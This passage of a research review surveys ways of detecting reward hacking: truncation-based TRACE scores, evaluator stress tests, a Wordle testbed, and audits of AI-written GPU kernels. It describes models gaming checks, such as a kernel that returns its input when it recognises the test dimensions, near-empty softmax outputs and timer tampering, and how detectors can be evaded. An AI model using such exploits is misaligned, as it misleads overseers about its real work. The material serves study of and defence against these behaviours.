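TRACE works only if honest answers depend on the reasoning, and often they don't. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 puzzle and maths tasks without planting a loophole. They cut the reasoning off at every token and scored how far this moved the probability of the final answer from its value with the full reasoning. A score near zero means the model had effectively chosen its answer before it began to reason.

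The score was below 0.1 at the end of training on 18 of the 40 tasks, and it had fallen during training on 19. On the low-scoring tasks, models trained to answer directly did about as well as those trained to reason first. When direct answers are correct, the truncation curve is high from the start, as it is for an exploiter. Comparing with the starting model would not always help tell the two apart, because ordinary training can also make the answer less dependent on the reasoning.

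Wang, Joshi and colleagues saw a similar change in multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where they suspect the model was guessing from the available answers. They also warn about overthinking, in which a model keeps writing after it has found the answer. For example, if an honest solver finds the answer after 300 words and stops at 400, it has the answer for the last 25% of its text. If it learns to continue to 1,000 words, it has the answer for the last 70%, and its TRACE score would rise from about 0.25 to 0.70 even though it did the same work to find the answer. This problem comes from cutting by percentage, since a fixed limit of 300 words would treat the two responses alike.

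### Later tests of TRACE

Two later studies ran TRACE on new sets of responses. Zhang and colleagues used two small models and slightly different loopholes. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were only partway through learning to exploit. The lead author of the TRACE study also worked on this paper. All the figures below are F1 scores, and the last column gives the scores of a language model that read the reasoning.

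| Study | Setting | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Joshi and colleagues | Maths, disguised answer | near 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Wang, Joshi and colleagues | Code, hinted solution | about 0.6 | below 0.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Maths, loophole learned in training | 0.84–0.91 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Maths, open hint and no training | 0.66–0.74 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Code, all three settings | 0.61–0.74 | 0.22–0.63 |
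| Wang, Pham and colleagues | Maths, early in training | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |
| Wang, Pham and colleagues | Code, during the transition | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| Wang, Pham and colleagues | Multiple-choice logic | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |

The strong maths result therefore applies to models that have fully learned a loophole, but not to models early in training, when a warning would be most useful. By the time TRACE worked well in maths, exploitation was already becoming obvious.

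The open hint tests the assumption that the starting model doesn't already exploit the loophole. Zhang and colleagues gave an untrained model the correct answer in a hint that began "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is". Some responses relied on the hint, and TRACE had more trouble separating them from honest ones. A starting model that already uses hints also raises the threshold. Suppose honest responses have a TRACE score of 0.35 and copied ones 0.95. If a quarter of the starting model's responses are copied, its average score, and therefore the threshold, is 0.50, so a milder exploit with a score of 0.45 would go undetected. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a small set of examples known to be free of loopholes.

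Wang, Pham and colleagues also tested whether TRACE was accurate enough to clean training data. They took a model that had partly learned to exploit, sampled responses that earned the reward, removed those TRACE flagged as suspicious and trained on the rest. In maths, accuracy without the loophole rose from 30.5% to 35.0%, compared with 32.0% when they chose the responses at random. In code, it fell from 19.6% to 15.4%, about the same as with random selection. Training on clean data from the start gave accuracies of 48.4% in maths and 36.5% in code.

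Their own detector did better. It computes how training on each response would change the model's weights, uses this to sort the responses into two groups, and has a strong language model inspect 16 examples from each. Its F1 was around 0.8 in code and multiple-choice logic, and in maths the filtered data raised accuracy to 37.1%. Unlike TRACE, it needs someone to recognise which group contains the exploits.

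All these experiments used small models, and those in the tests that Wang, Joshi and colleagues describe had at most about 14 billion parameters. A stronger model can solve more problems with little or no written reasoning, so its honest curve should rise earlier and look more like an exploiter's. The text monitor was worse at detecting exploits as the exploiting model grew stronger and wrote more convincing reasoning.

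Planted loopholes are also simpler than many real ones. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) presents an unrelated benchmark, also called TRACE, with 517 coding sessions covering 54 kinds of exploit. GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the exploits when it could compare several sessions, and 45% when it saw one session at a time. Detectors trained on known exploits can do far better on similar cases. *HACKTRACE* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.998 for attempts at the same coding problem. A simple baseline using 22 static features reached 0.985, so most of the exploits in that test set were apparently easy to recognise after training on labelled examples.

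Training against the TRACE score could also stop it from detecting exploitation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that a model penalised for a high score would learn to use the loophole only after reasoning at length. Its performance would then drop sharply when its reasoning was truncated, as an honest solver's does.

### Comparing two kinds of sensitivity

One way to make a fragile score more informative is to compare it with the effect of a different change. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, propose this for models trained to please an automated judge, which may give higher marks for bullet points and headers whatever the content. Their Evaluator Stress Test rewrites each answer five times with a new format and the same content. It then makes five versions that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract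 its key points. If J is the judge's score, the two sensitivities are the average drops

$$\Delta_{\text{fmt}}=J(y)-\mathbb{E}[J(y_{\text{fmt}})],\qquad \Delta_{\text{cnt}}=J(y)-\mathbb{E}[J(y_{\text{cnt}})],$$

and the test flags the answer y when

$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon}$$

exceeds a threshold, set at 0.6 after calibration on labelled examples. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Automatic checks discard a rewritten version if its meaning has drifted too far from the original.

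In one legitimate answer, changing the format lowered the score by 0.08 and changing the content lowered it by 0.15, so G is about 0.35. In an answer that human raters marked down as repetitive, changing the format lowered the score by 0.31, but changing the content raised it by 0.12, a sensitivity of −0.12. The formula assumes that neither sensitivity is negative, so G is about 1.6 here, outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues state. G also doesn't reflect how large the drops in score are. If ε is negligible, an answer with drops of only 0.02 and 0.01 has a G of 0.67, and the test flags it even though its score barely depends on the format.

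For reinforcement learning, Akter and colleagues give 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, the same figures that Shihab and colleagues had reported for their six detectors on 2,156 training episodes. About 21.3% of the episodes, or roughly 460, involved hacking, so these rates correspond to about 375 caught exploits and 100 false alarms. None of the six detectors perturbs the environment, so the figures do not test the paper's suggestion to change physics settings to expose an agent that relies on a simulator bug. Removing either of the two detectors that compare the proxy with the true outcome reduced F1 from 0.80 to 0.76, a larger drop than removing any other detector caused.

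The language-model experiments did use perturbations. Across 1,200 labelled cases, the headline figures for the combined system are 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, though the paper's breakdown by component gives 71.7% and 75.2%. In the same breakdown, removing the stress test lowers F1 from 0.734 to 0.694. Used alone, the stress test caught 76.4% of the exploits that depended on format, but only 14.2% of confident false statements, 11.7% of cases of flattery and 18.3% of invented citations. The last three kinds work in any format, so changing the format doesn't disturb them. Tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores caught 67% to 71% of them.

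The false alarm rate was low, at 3.2%, when answers had genuinely improved. In the reinforcement-learning study, however, unusual but legitimate strategies caused 42% of the 50 false alarms the researchers examined. One simulated robot began to run backwards, and a detector flagged it because its action sequence was abnormal. The new movement eventually made the robot 12% more energy-efficient.

### A matched honest control in Wordle

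An exploiting policy usually differs from an honest one in several ways besides the exploit. A detector may be picking up one of those other differences, and only a well-chosen honest control can reveal that. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, from August 2026, ran such a control in a game where the player has six guesses to find a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. The flawed proxy gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones, while the true score rewarded solving the game quickly.

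Seven training runs of a model with 0.5 billion parameters failed to produce exploitation, meaning a policy that raised the proxy and lowered the true score. In the early runs, exploiting the proxy was worth only about 0.03 to 0.04 more than playing well. A later version raised this advantage to about 1.2, and the model began to prolong its games but had stopped by the end of training. The training also included a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which works like a fixed shadow price on that movement. Setting the penalty to zero didn't produce exploitation either. A trained policy may not use a planted loophole even when it is profitable, so the policy has to be labelled as exploitative or not from its behaviour.

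Training the model to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles finally produced exploiters. One apparent success lowered the true score by 0.051, but two repetitions changed it by −0.002 and +0.002, and the result was withdrawn. A more reliable exploiter solved more games than the starting policy (64.5% against 53.0%) but took longer over them. Its proxy score rose from 0.390 to 0.527, and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

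The diagnostics used 2,000 recorded games by an honest policy to estimate how a new policy would score, without tightening the limit. They weighted each game by the probability that the new policy would make the recorded guesses, divided by the probability that the honest policy would. When the two policies differ greatly, a few games carry nearly all the weight, and the effective sample size, as a share of all the games, is close to zero. It was 0.00 for all three exploiters tested and 0.64 for a slightly different honest policy.

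The study then tested a much better honest player, whose effective sample size was only 0.03. This showed that the measure, which had looked like a successful detector, was responding mainly to distance from the recorded policy. To separate distance from exploitation, the study adjusted the randomness of an honest policy until the variance of its weights was close to the exploiter's. This matched control was clearly honest, since its true score was 0.347, compared with 0.256 for the recorded policy.

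The study then computed six diagnostics on 20 subsets of the games. Three of them, including the effective sample size, still separated the exploiter from the control perfectly. But under a stricter condition that the study had set in advance, a diagnostic counted as specific to hacking only if its correlation with the estimated gap between proxy and true score exceeded its correlation with distance by 0.15. None of the six met this condition. The effective sample size came closest, but its correlation with the gap was 0.44 and it needed 0.50.

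This negative result is weak. The study estimated the gap between proxy and true score with the same weights that had made the exploiter's other estimates unreliable. It also compared only one exploiter with one control, using a single random seed. The study does not establish whether the three diagnostics detected exploitation or some other difference between the two policies.

A simpler measure, the share of guesses that the honest policy would almost never make, ordered the policies better. It was at most 0.05 for honest policies, 0.12 for a policy that had simply become worse, and 0.15 to 0.16 for the exploiters. But it was also 0.12 for the withdrawn exploiter, whose true score had not reliably changed. It could also fail to detect an exploiter that used only familiar words.

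A tightening test in this game would reduce the number of guesses allowed. Assuming unsolved games used all six guesses, the reliable exploiter took about 5.0 guesses per solved game and the starting policy about 4.1. With a limit of four, the exploiter should therefore lose a larger share of its solved games than the starting policy, so in this game the exploiter's solve rate would be the one to collapse. Its average tile score per guess might hardly change, because it collects most of its yellow tiles before it tries to solve the word.

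## Audits of GPU code: tightening an error tolerance

When a language model writes a faster version of a numerical routine, an automatic check usually accepts it if its output is within a small tolerance of the correct output. Here the tolerance is the constraint and speed is the measure of performance. Audits of such code have found many exploits, but tightening the tolerance was a poor way to detect most of them. A tighter tolerance rejected routines with ordinary rounding error and still accepted some that skipped nearly all the computation. New test inputs and a different error measure caught exploits that it missed. Tightening the tolerance can help detect code that uses less precise arithmetic than the task requires, but only if testers set the tolerance separately for each task.

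### The tolerance as a limit

Modern AI systems do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). A kernel is a low-level program that performs one such calculation. In KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, a model receives a calculation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to write a faster kernel for it. The 250 tasks consist of 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 chains of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (Level 3). The score is the speedup, which is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's.

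A kernel gets credit for speed only if its output is correct. The benchmark software runs the kernel and the PyTorch version on the same random inputs, then compares each number ŷ in the kernel's output with PyTorch's number y. Every pair must satisfy

$$|\hat y-y|\;\le\;\tau+\tau\,|y|,$$

where τ is the tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because computers round their results, and two correct programs can round differently.

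For a finished kernel and fixed inputs, the frozen curve has a single step, because the kernel passes at every τ above some value that depends on its errors and fails at every τ below it. A tightening test therefore ranks kernels by the size of their errors and can separate exploits from honest work only if the exploits have larger errors.

### Seven models at two tolerances

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, ran this test on kernels from seven models. They took five kernels per task from each model, counted the task as solved if at least one was correct, and used the fastest correct one to measure speed. They then compared a tolerance of 10⁻³ with 10⁻⁴, which is KernelBench's default for 32-bit numbers. These are the results for Level 1, where the average speedup is a geometric mean over the solved tasks:

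| Model | Solved at 10⁻³ | Solved at 10⁻⁴ | Average speedup at 10⁻³ | Average speedup at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 73% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.70 |

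Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each lost about a quarter of their solved tasks under the tighter tolerance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to rounding error in tasks that add up very many numbers, rather than to exploitation. A tester looking for collapses would still suspect these three models and clear Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On a computer, the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Adding another 1 still changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A fast GPU kernel splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel, so it rounds differently from the PyTorch version even if both are correct.

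The expected size of this error is roughly

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{N},\qquad \varepsilon\approx 1.2\times10^{-7},$$

where ε is the relative spacing of 32-bit numbers and N is how many numbers the kernel adds. For a million numbers this gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, already above the stricter tolerance. Zhang and colleagues estimate that several sums in a row, combined with functions such as exponentials, can raise the error to about 6 × 10⁻⁴. They chose 10⁻³ for their own rankings for this reason, and they argue that the default of 10⁻⁴ suits two programs that add in the same order.

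This argument relies on the expected error, and the paper does not report an inspection of each rejected kernel. However, the kernels in this comparison had already passed tests on four sets of inputs, which makes it less likely that many of them were exploits. The losses were also smaller at the other levels, with GPT-5.5 falling from 99% to 96.9% on Level 2 and from 96% to 90% on Level 3.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's flat result is not evidence of better code either, because it solved no more tasks than GPT-5.5 at the stricter tolerance. Its result may be flat because the tasks it failed at 10⁻³ already included the long sums that the other models failed only at 10⁻⁴.

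Tolerances usually vary by powers of ten, so the loss per factor of ten is easier to interpret than proportional sensitivity. Going from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ cuts the tolerance by 90%, and GPT-5.5's share of solved tasks fell by 16%, so the proportional sensitivity is only 0.18. A further cut to 10⁻⁵ would also be ten times stricter, but it would remove only another 9% of the original tolerance.

### Why the average speed rose

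GPT-5.5's average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25 when the tolerance tightened, even though its kernels did not become faster. The average covers only solved tasks, and the tasks that dropped out had slow kernels, so the increase reflects survivorship bias.

The published figures show roughly how slow those kernels were. With 99 tasks averaging 0.90 and 83 averaging 1.25, the 16 that dropped out must have had an average speedup s of about

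$$\ln s=\frac{99\ln 0.90-83\ln 1.25}{16}\approx-1.81,\qquad s\approx 0.16.$$

On average, the lost kernels took about six times as long as PyTorch. This assumes that the same kernel represented each surviving task at both tolerances. If a slower kernel sometimes replaced it at the tighter tolerance, the lost kernels were even slower than this estimate. For Kimi K2.6, the same calculation gives an average speed of 0.04 times PyTorch's, so its lost kernels took about 25 times as long.

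Survivor bias can also reverse the sign of the apparent shadow price. Loosening the tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup, which seems to give extra tolerance a negative value, even though an optimal kernel writer could never do worse under a looser limit.

A score with a fixed denominator avoids the problem. If testers report the share of all tasks for which a kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch, tightening the tolerance on a fixed set of kernels cannot raise the score. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's benchmark of GPU code, similarly gives a failed kernel a score of zero and averages over every problem.

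Exploits of a speed benchmark are meant to make kernels look fast, so removing them should usually lower the average speed of the kernels that remain. In the tolerance test, the average speed rose for six of the seven models and stayed the same for the other, which suggests that the tighter tolerance mostly removed kernels that weren't exploits.

### Exploits with no error to detect

One Level 1 task is ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. KernelBench draws the test inputs from between 0 and 1, so none is negative and the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the input has the dimensions used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returns it unchanged. Its speedup was 374x, the highest Zhang and colleagues observed in the benchmark.

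This kernel's error is zero, so it passes at any tolerance. In a tightening test, it would look more trustworthy than a legitimate kernel that sums a million numbers. Zhang and colleagues exposed it by reversing the sign of the inputs. The correct output is then zero everywhere, but the kernel still returns the negative inputs, so its error is up to 1.

They repeated every correctness test with the inputs multiplied by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed one of the four. Not all of these were exploits. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, a known mistake that can leave mostly rounding error. It passed the standard test with an error below 10⁻⁴, so the stricter tolerance would have accepted it too. With the inputs multiplied by 3, its error was 0.236.

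The new inputs removed fast kernels, which the tighter tolerance did not. With PyTorch's original settings, GPT-5.5's average speedup on Level 1 fell from 1.37 to 1.17. If a kernel about as fast as PyTorch replaced the ReLU kernel, that change alone can account for more than a third of the drop.

Changing the inputs works only if the tester changes the right property. The ReLU kernel contains a correct program for inputs of any other size, so a tester who varied the dimensions would have run that program and found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions fixed partly for this reason and partly because tailoring a kernel to a known size is a legitimate and important way to make it fast.

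Some suspicious kernels passed all four sets of inputs. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six. In a manual review, four of these were judged to be real exploits and two to be legitimately tailored to a known size.

One of the four kernels, written by Kimi K2.6, had a speedup of 8.3. The task is to compare a grid of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions with a list of targets, each +1 or −1, and average the penalties for mismatches. Each target belongs to a column of the grid, but the kernel applies the targets to rows instead. The standard inputs are random and the average covers about a billion entries, so the right and wrong averages typically differ by only about 10⁻⁵. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would therefore still accept this kernel. Structured inputs would expose the error. For example, if every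 prediction equalled its column's target, the correct average would be 0, but the kernel would return about 1.

Another of the four shows that exploits can be hard to label. The task is to output the running product of a row of numbers. GPT-5.5's kernel stops once the product is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and leaves the rest of the row at zero. With the test inputs, this happens within about the first 150 of the 32,768 numbers, which gives a speedup of 4.3. Zhang and colleagues count this as an exploit. But zero times any finite number is zero, so the kernel's output is wrong only if an infinity or an undefined value comes later in the row. The kernel's speed therefore depends on the test inputs much more than its correctness does.

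Three Level 2 tasks were themselves flawed because their operations cancel out, making the correct output zero for every input. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, with speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Because zero is the correct answer, these solutions would pass with any tolerance or inputs, so Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks.

The speed measurement was also flawed. PyTorch had been running with a common GPU acceleration mode switched off, so a kernel could look fast just by switching it on. Correcting this lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup on Level 2 from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs lowered it further to 0.85. Across all three levels, the two corrections together lowered its average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88.

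A tighter tolerance would also have missed an earlier flaw in KernelBench. In *Kevin*, a project that trained a model to write kernels, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) found that a kernel could receive memory that still held PyTorch's correct answer. A kernel that calculated only part of the output would then pass, because the memory already contained the correct numbers for the rest. They fixed this by running the kernel before the PyTorch version, not by changing the tolerance.

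### Correct answers smaller than the tolerance

Other exploits do produce errors, but tiny ones, because the correct values are tiny. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested whether an all-zero output could pass the first 60 Level 1 tasks. Under the benchmark's rule, such an output (ŷ = 0) passes whenever every correct value is smaller than about τ. It passed four of the 60 tasks at 10⁻², KernelBench's tolerance for 16-bit numbers, and still passed two at 10⁻⁴.

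One of those two tasks is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so the average share is about 0.0000025. Agarwal and colleagues found two exploits of this task among their own results, and neither triggered the benchmark's separate check for cheating.

One kernel split each row into blocks of 1,024 and made each block add up to 1, so the whole row added up to 384. It had a speedup of 1.741, and for two days they thought it was their best result. Its typical output is about 0.001, which passes at a tolerance of 10⁻² but would fail at 10⁻⁴. The other kernel filled in only 0.3% of the output and had a speedup of 283. They investigated it only because such a speedup is physically impossible for this task. This kernel would still pass at 10⁻⁴, since even an empty output does.

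The tolerance would reject an empty output here only if it were below the largest correct value, about 4 × 10⁻⁶. A tolerance that strict, if applied to every task, would reject legitimate kernels whose long sums have errors a hundred times larger.

Agarwal and colleagues instead measured the error relative to the size of the correct output. One of their checks requires

$$\frac{\lVert\hat y-y\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}<0.02,$$

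where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. An output of zeros has a relative error of exactly 1, however small the correct values are. The nearly empty output also scores about 1, and the kernel that worked in blocks scores about 383, because its values are about 384 times too large. Both are far above the threshold.

They also propose checking how much of the output a kernel fills in, and whether known rules hold, such as softmax rows summing to 1. They write that any one of their proposed checks detects both exploits. That seems too strong for the check on how much is filled in, since the kernel that worked in blocks fills in its whole output.

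The table shows how several of these kernels respond to a stricter tolerance and what does expose them. Some of the 10⁻⁴ entries come from the calculations above, not from a recorded test.

| Kernel | Passes at 10⁻² | Passes at 10⁻⁴ | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest long sums, error 6 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes | No | No fault |
| ReLU that returns its input | Yes | Yes | Negative inputs |
| Variance from nearly equal numbers | Yes | Yes | Larger or smaller inputs |
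| Softmax in blocks | Yes | No | Relative error |
| Nearly empty softmax | Yes | Yes | Relative error |
| Penalty with targets by row | Yes | Yes | Structured inputs or reading the code |

Relative error misses some problems too. It is zero for the ReLU kernel on the standard inputs and about 0.00001 for the penalty kernel. It can also cause false alarms if calculated badly. Agarwal and colleagues at one point used a formula that could divide by a number as small as 10⁻¹², which made three correct kernels appear wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

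Another option is to change the task so that an empty answer no longer passes. When Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 new tasks, the largest correct output in one draft was only 1.25 times the tolerance. They rescaled the starting values, and afterwards the largest correct output in every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

### Where a tighter tolerance helps

A kernel can also gain speed by doing 32-bit work in 16-bit arithmetic and converting the result back. It still does most of the calculation, and it passes the check only because the lost precision falls just within the tolerance. Lin and colleagues found that this was the most common exploit when AI agents optimised the problems in their benchmark. Their checks flagged 589 kernels (14.5% of all submissions), of which 259 (6.4% of all submissions) used this exploit. Most of the other 330 tampered with the timer, hid work from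 it or reused stored answers. Those tricks can leave the output exactly right, so no tolerance would catch them.

Lin and colleagues list tighter tolerances as the defence against lowered precision, and the arithmetic supports this. Between 1 and 2, the numbers that the common 16-bit format can store are about 0.001 apart, so a single rounding can cause an error of up to 0.0005. An error of that size passes at a tolerance of 10⁻³ but fails at 10⁻⁴.

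But honest 32-bit kernels with several long sums can have errors of about the same size, 0.0006. A single tolerance for all tasks must therefore either accept some lowered precision or reject some honest work. Setting a tolerance for each task can do better, because an honest 32-bit kernel is unlikely to have an error of 0.0005 on a task without long sums. Lin and colleagues set their tolerances by running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs to measure how much error to allow, then adding a margin of 25%. They don't report how many exploits the tolerances alone caught, as they also monitored the program as it ran and had a language model read the code.

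The rules determine whether lowering precision is an exploit. Lin and colleagues allow it when the input and output keep the required number format and the result meets a tight tolerance, because some problems don't need full 32-bit precision.

A tolerance set for each operation appears to detect more faults. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) describes a method by Dipankar Sarkar that runs a correct kernel many times and sets the tolerance at 1.5 times the error that 95% of the runs stay below. On kernels with deliberately added faults, this raised the detection rate from 73.2% to 82.4%, or 229 more faulty kernels out of 2,467. It also raised false alarms from none to 20 in 1,882 tests of correct kernels. That is a good trade for many purposes, but the method requires a correct kernel for every operation, and nearly a fifth of the faults still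 went undetected.

Developers can also apply a stricter tolerance while a system is still searching for fast kernels. In *The FM Agent*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Baidu did this for some Level 3 tasks, cutting the tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. Their system still found kernels 2.08 to 20.77 times as fast as code from PyTorch's compiler. They report no search at the looser tolerance, so we can't tell how much the stricter one reduced the speedups. A small error also doesn't rule out an exploit like the ReLU kernel.

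In the largest comparison, Shah and Shrestha examined 2,638 kernels that another system had already accepted. KernelBench's check passed 93.7% of them at a tolerance of 10⁻² and 84.6% at 10⁻⁴. They also ran ten stricter tests, covering unusual inputs, new dimensions and repeated runs. At 10⁻², 1,487 kernels passed KernelBench's check but failed at least one of these tests. At 10⁻⁴, 1,263 still did.

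By this standard, tightening caused few false alarms. It rejected about 240 more kernels, and about 224 of them had also failed the stricter tests. This differs from what Zhang and colleagues found on Level 1, perhaps partly because some of the stricter tests also have error limits and would reject the same kernels for the same reason. The bigger weakness was that about 85% of the faulty kernels that had passed at 10⁻² also passed at 10⁻⁴.

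Many of those faults go undetected however tight the tolerance is. One test puts infinities and undefined values into the input and checks that they appear in the right places in the output. Another runs the kernel five times and requires identical results. The tests found 1,043 kernels (39.5%) with a fault that no tolerance, however loose, would allow. Of these, 868 had replaced an infinity or an undefined value with an ordinary number. Without the test for those values, the total falls to 229 (8.7%).

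Faults of this kind are often careless programming, so these counts measure incorrect code and not exploitation. Occasionally the fault also made the kernel fast. One matrix multiplication kernel had a recorded speedup of 4.04 because it returned the same block of memory on every call, so a later call could overwrite an earlier answer.

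## What loophole use by regulated firms reveals

A regulator cannot rerun a carmaker under a stricter limit the way a tester can retrain a policy, so economists have to estimate a law's shadow price from what firms already do. One method uses a loophole with a known cost, which equals the shadow price as long as a firm uses the loophole and could use more of it. Studies of US carmakers and banks found low shadow prices this way. However, the method requires researchers to know about the loophole already, so these studies do not show that a shadow price can reveal an unknown one. Clusters of firms just inside a legal threshold are easier to spot, but legal behaviour can produce them too.

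### Credit for cars that ran on petrol

The US corporate average fuel economy (CAFE) standards set a minimum for the average miles per gallon (mpg) of the new vehicles each company sells. For passenger cars, the minimum was 27.5 mpg from 1990 to 2010. The average is the number of vehicles divided by the gallons of fuel they would use if each drove one mile (Jacobsen 2012, *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*).

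A law of 1988 gave carmakers extra credit for flexible-fuel vehicles, which can run on petrol or on E85, a blend with up to 85% ethanol. The credit formula assumes that drivers use each fuel half the time. It also counts a gallon of E85 as only 0.15 gallons, according to NHTSA, the road-safety agency that administers the standards. Suppose a car travels 25 miles on a gallon of petrol and 18 on a gallon of E85. Its recorded fuel use per mile is

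$$\frac{0.5}{25}+\frac{0.5\times 0.15}{18}\approx 0.0242\ \text{gallons},$$

which is equivalent to about 41 mpg. But owners had put E85 in these vehicles only a very small percentage of the time, as the US Environmental Protection Agency noted in Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA fuel economy announcement notes problems with E85* (2012). A car that ran only on petrol still used a gallon every 25 miles, so the company's recorded average rose without saving any fuel.

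The credit for vehicles able to run on alternative fuel was a loophole in the fuel-economy standard, which was meant to reduce petrol use. Carmakers did supply the vehicles the credit was meant to encourage, and NHTSA (2004) cited the resulting fleet when it extended the credit for four more model years.

Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, used this loophole to estimate the standard's shadow price. In simplified form, let a be the extra cost of making one vehicle flexible-fuel, and s the share of its fleet that a company must convert to raise its recorded average by 1 mpg. Spread over every vehicle sold, the extra mile per gallon costs a × s. If the company is free to convert slightly more or fewer vehicles, it maximises profit where

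$$\lambda=\text{marginal cost of real improvement}=a\times s.$$

Otherwise it could save money by shifting between better engines and conversions. Researchers can observe a and s, but not the cost of real improvement, which includes profits lost by selling smaller cars.

To raise its average from 27.5 to 28.5 mpg, a company must cut recorded fuel use by about 0.0013 gallons per mile for each vehicle sold. Converting the car in the example cuts its recorded use by 0.0158 gallons per mile, so the company would have to convert about 8% of its fleet. The Mackinac Center, a US think tank, reports that Anderson and Sallee estimate a conversion costs $100 to $200. The extra mile per gallon would then cost $8 to $16 per vehicle sold.

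This is close to the published estimate of $9 to $27. Anderson and Sallee (2009) gave a range of $8 to $28 in their working paper.

### Does the condition hold?

The condition requires that carmakers used the credit to meet the standard and could have used more of it. *The cost of CAFE standards* (2009), a blog post about a seminar by Sallee, mentions checks of both points. Carmakers appeared to use the credit strategically, and none had reached the legal cap of 1.2 mpg.

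The companies' statements partly support this. Ford told NHTSA that the credit was a major factor in its decision to build these vehicles in large numbers. General Motors called it a major factor for some models but also mentioned demand from fleet buyers and emission rules. If a company would have built some of the vehicles anyway, it did not incur their extra cost to relax the standard. The Mackinac Center reports that Anderson and Sallee found equal prices for vehicles with and without flexible-fuel capacity, which suggests that higher sale prices did not offset the cost.

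Another method gave a much higher shadow price. Jacobsen studied Ford, General Motors and Chrysler from 1997 to 2001. A company constrained by the standard should charge more for inefficient cars, and less for efficient ones, than demand alone would justify. Jacobsen used these price differences to estimate a cost of several hundred dollars per car for each mile per gallon.

Fuel prices explain part of the gap. Petrol cost $1.45 a gallon in Jacobsen's data, so buyers had less reason to want efficient cars and the standard was harder to meet. In a simulation at $3.50, the shadow price fell to zero for Ford's cars and General Motors' light trucks, and by more than half for the other fleets. So the shadow price of the same rule can change greatly without any new exploitation.

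The fine for missing the standard doesn't settle which estimate is right either. Anderson and Sallee treat the fine, $55 per vehicle for each mile per gallon below the standard, as a plausible upper bound on the shadow price, because a company could pay it instead of complying. But a violation can damage a company's public image and its influence with politicians, so Jacobsen allows the shadow price to exceed the fine.

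It is also puzzling that carmakers did not use more of such a cheap credit. Jacobsen suggests that the standard may have been barely binding, or that the companies may have failed to act in their own interest. If they were not maximising profit, the loophole's cost would not reveal λ.

A low λ may reflect cheap credits rather than cheap fuel savings. The 2009 blog post assumed that a real improvement from 25 to 26 mpg would cost $20 per vehicle. Over 100,000 miles, the car would use 154 fewer gallons, at a cost of about 13 cents per gallon saved. One reader objected that a carmaker complying through flexible-fuel vehicles saves no fuel at all. Both can be right, because a small real improvement would cost about as much as the credit at the optimum, but the carmaker wouldn't have to make it. Like the firm that had to cut its emissions by 10 units, it could meet a stricter standard with more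 credits until it reached the cap on them.

### Guarantees that avoided capital rules

Banks must fund part of their assets with capital, which comes mostly from their owners and absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. Before the 2008 crisis, large banks moved assets into conduits, separate companies that paid for the assets by issuing commercial paper, a form of short-term debt. The conduits' paper usually fell due within 30 days, and the banks guaranteed that investors would be repaid.

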